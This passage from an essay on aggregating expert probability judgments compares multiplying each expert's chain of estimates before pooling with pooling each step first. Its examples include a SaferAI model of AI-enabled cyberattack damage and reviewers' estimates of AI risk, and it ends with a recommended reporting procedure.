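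Pooling only totals can hide the fact that people agree on a total for incompatible reasons. Eva gave the two steps in a chain 20% and 90%, and Finn gave them 90% and 20%, so both arrive at 18%. Dietrich and List note that such a consensus can be "spurious" because people may not agree on its basis. Averaging the steps first gives 55% for each and 30% overall, although neither person believes those figures.

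Neither figure is right if Eva and Finn have different expertise. If each knows more about the step they doubt, the analyst should move towards 20% for both steps, and so towards a total of 4%. If each knows more about the other step, the analyst should move towards 90% for both, and so towards 81%. An analyst who saw only Eva's and Finn's totals would not know there was a choice to make.

### How recent AI risk models combine experts

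The same choice arises in models that estimate the harm from particular uses of AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that such models must at first rely heavily on experts' estimates, since many AI risks have no historical precedent. The models also divide a path to harm into steps, so they need a rule for combining the experts' answers.

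Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply before pooling. The work, led by researchers at SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates yearly economic damage from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a successful one. The chance of success is itself a chain of probabilities, one for each tactic the attack requires.

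Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine models, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For each expert, Murray and colleagues turned the estimates and confidence intervals into probability distributions. They then drew values for all the factors from that expert's distributions, calculated the damage and repeated this many times. Finally, they mixed the results from all the experts to get the final distribution.

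If each expert contributes the same number of draws, the mean of the mixture is the average of the experts' own expected damage, which is arithmetic pooling after multiplication. This keeps one expert's high estimate for the number of attackers together with the same expert's high estimate for the harm they cause. It therefore preserves the correlation between factors that comes from disagreement among experts, which synthetic forecasts would remove.

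The order can matter more here than in a chain of probabilities, because probabilities are capped at 100% and the number of attackers and the harm they cause are not. Murray and colleagues found that experts' estimates of how far AI would raise these quantities varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Suppose one expert's figures are ten times another's for each of the four factors, so that the higher total is 10,000 times the lower one. Multiplying first gives an average of about 5,000 times the lower total, while pooling first gives only 915 times. Pooling first therefore leaves out most of the danger if the higher expert is right about how attackers will use AI, but multiplying first lets that expert's estimates determine the result even if they simply tend to give large numbers.

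The discussion between rounds may also affect the choice. It can correct individual mistakes, but it can lead experts to adopt the same mistake, and pooling first does not protect against errors that everyone shares. Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale. The same concern applies there, because simulated experts that rely on the same model are unlikely to err independently.

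Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They publish detailed estimates partly so that experts can find exactly where they disagree.

### A procedure for reporting

Clemen and Winkler (1999) concluded in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* that no single process for combining expert judgments is best in all circumstances. An analyst therefore has to document the choice, and much of that work happens before any pooling.

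The analyst should first keep each person's full chain, because it can't be recovered from the pooled steps. The published data should have one row per person, with missing answers left blank and the original answers of 0% and 100% preserved. Readers can then calculate the pooled steps themselves. Respondents' reasons should appear beside their numbers if they agree to it. If some people skipped questions, the analyst should compare the two orders using only the complete chains, then show separately what changes when the others are included. Otherwise, a difference caused by who is included could be mistaken for an effect of the order.

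The analyst should also ask each person directly for the total probability, preferably before showing them the steps. The analyst can then show them the product of their answers to the steps and ask whether they accept it. Only the respondent can explain a mismatch as large as one superforecaster's 5% against 0.007%. The analyst should keep the first answers alongside any revised ones.

When an analyst corrects such inconsistencies by formula, the result can also depend on whether the correction comes before or after averaging. In an example from *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Amira gives 50% to a flu pandemic and 10% to no pandemic, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. One way to correct each pair is to scale both numbers so that they sum to 100%. Correcting first gives Amira 83.3% and Benito 25% for a pandemic, which average 54.2%. Averaging first gives 35% for each possibility,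 which scale to 50%.

Repairing the estimates before pooling gives the same result as repairing them afterwards if the repair suits the pooling rule. This holds for averaging when the repair adds the same amount to each probability, and for rescaled geometric pooling when the repair scales the probabilities. These results are for a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, so they don't directly cover a chain of conditional estimates with a separate answer for the total. Reporting the direct totals and the products separately is simpler and hides less.

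Next, the analyst should calculate both orders from the same answers and state the pooling rule, the weights and any values substituted for zeros. A reader can't reproduce a result reported only as "The experts' combined estimate was 5%." If the analyst uses one order for the headline estimate, they should say whether they chose it because the experts' disagreements look like errors or like competing views of how the world works. Raw geometric pooling gives the same result in either order, but that isn't evidence for either interpretation.

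A short report on the nine reviewers who completed Carlsmith's chain could read as follows. With equal weights and arithmetic pooling, the risk is 11.2% when multiplying first and 5.6% when pooling first. The reviewers' stated totals average 13.6%. The headline figure is 11.2%, because the reviewers' written reasons suggest that they hold rival views and don't differ only in how cautious they are with numbers. Without Kokotajlo's estimates, the multiply-first result falls to 7.1% and the pool-first result to 4.0%.
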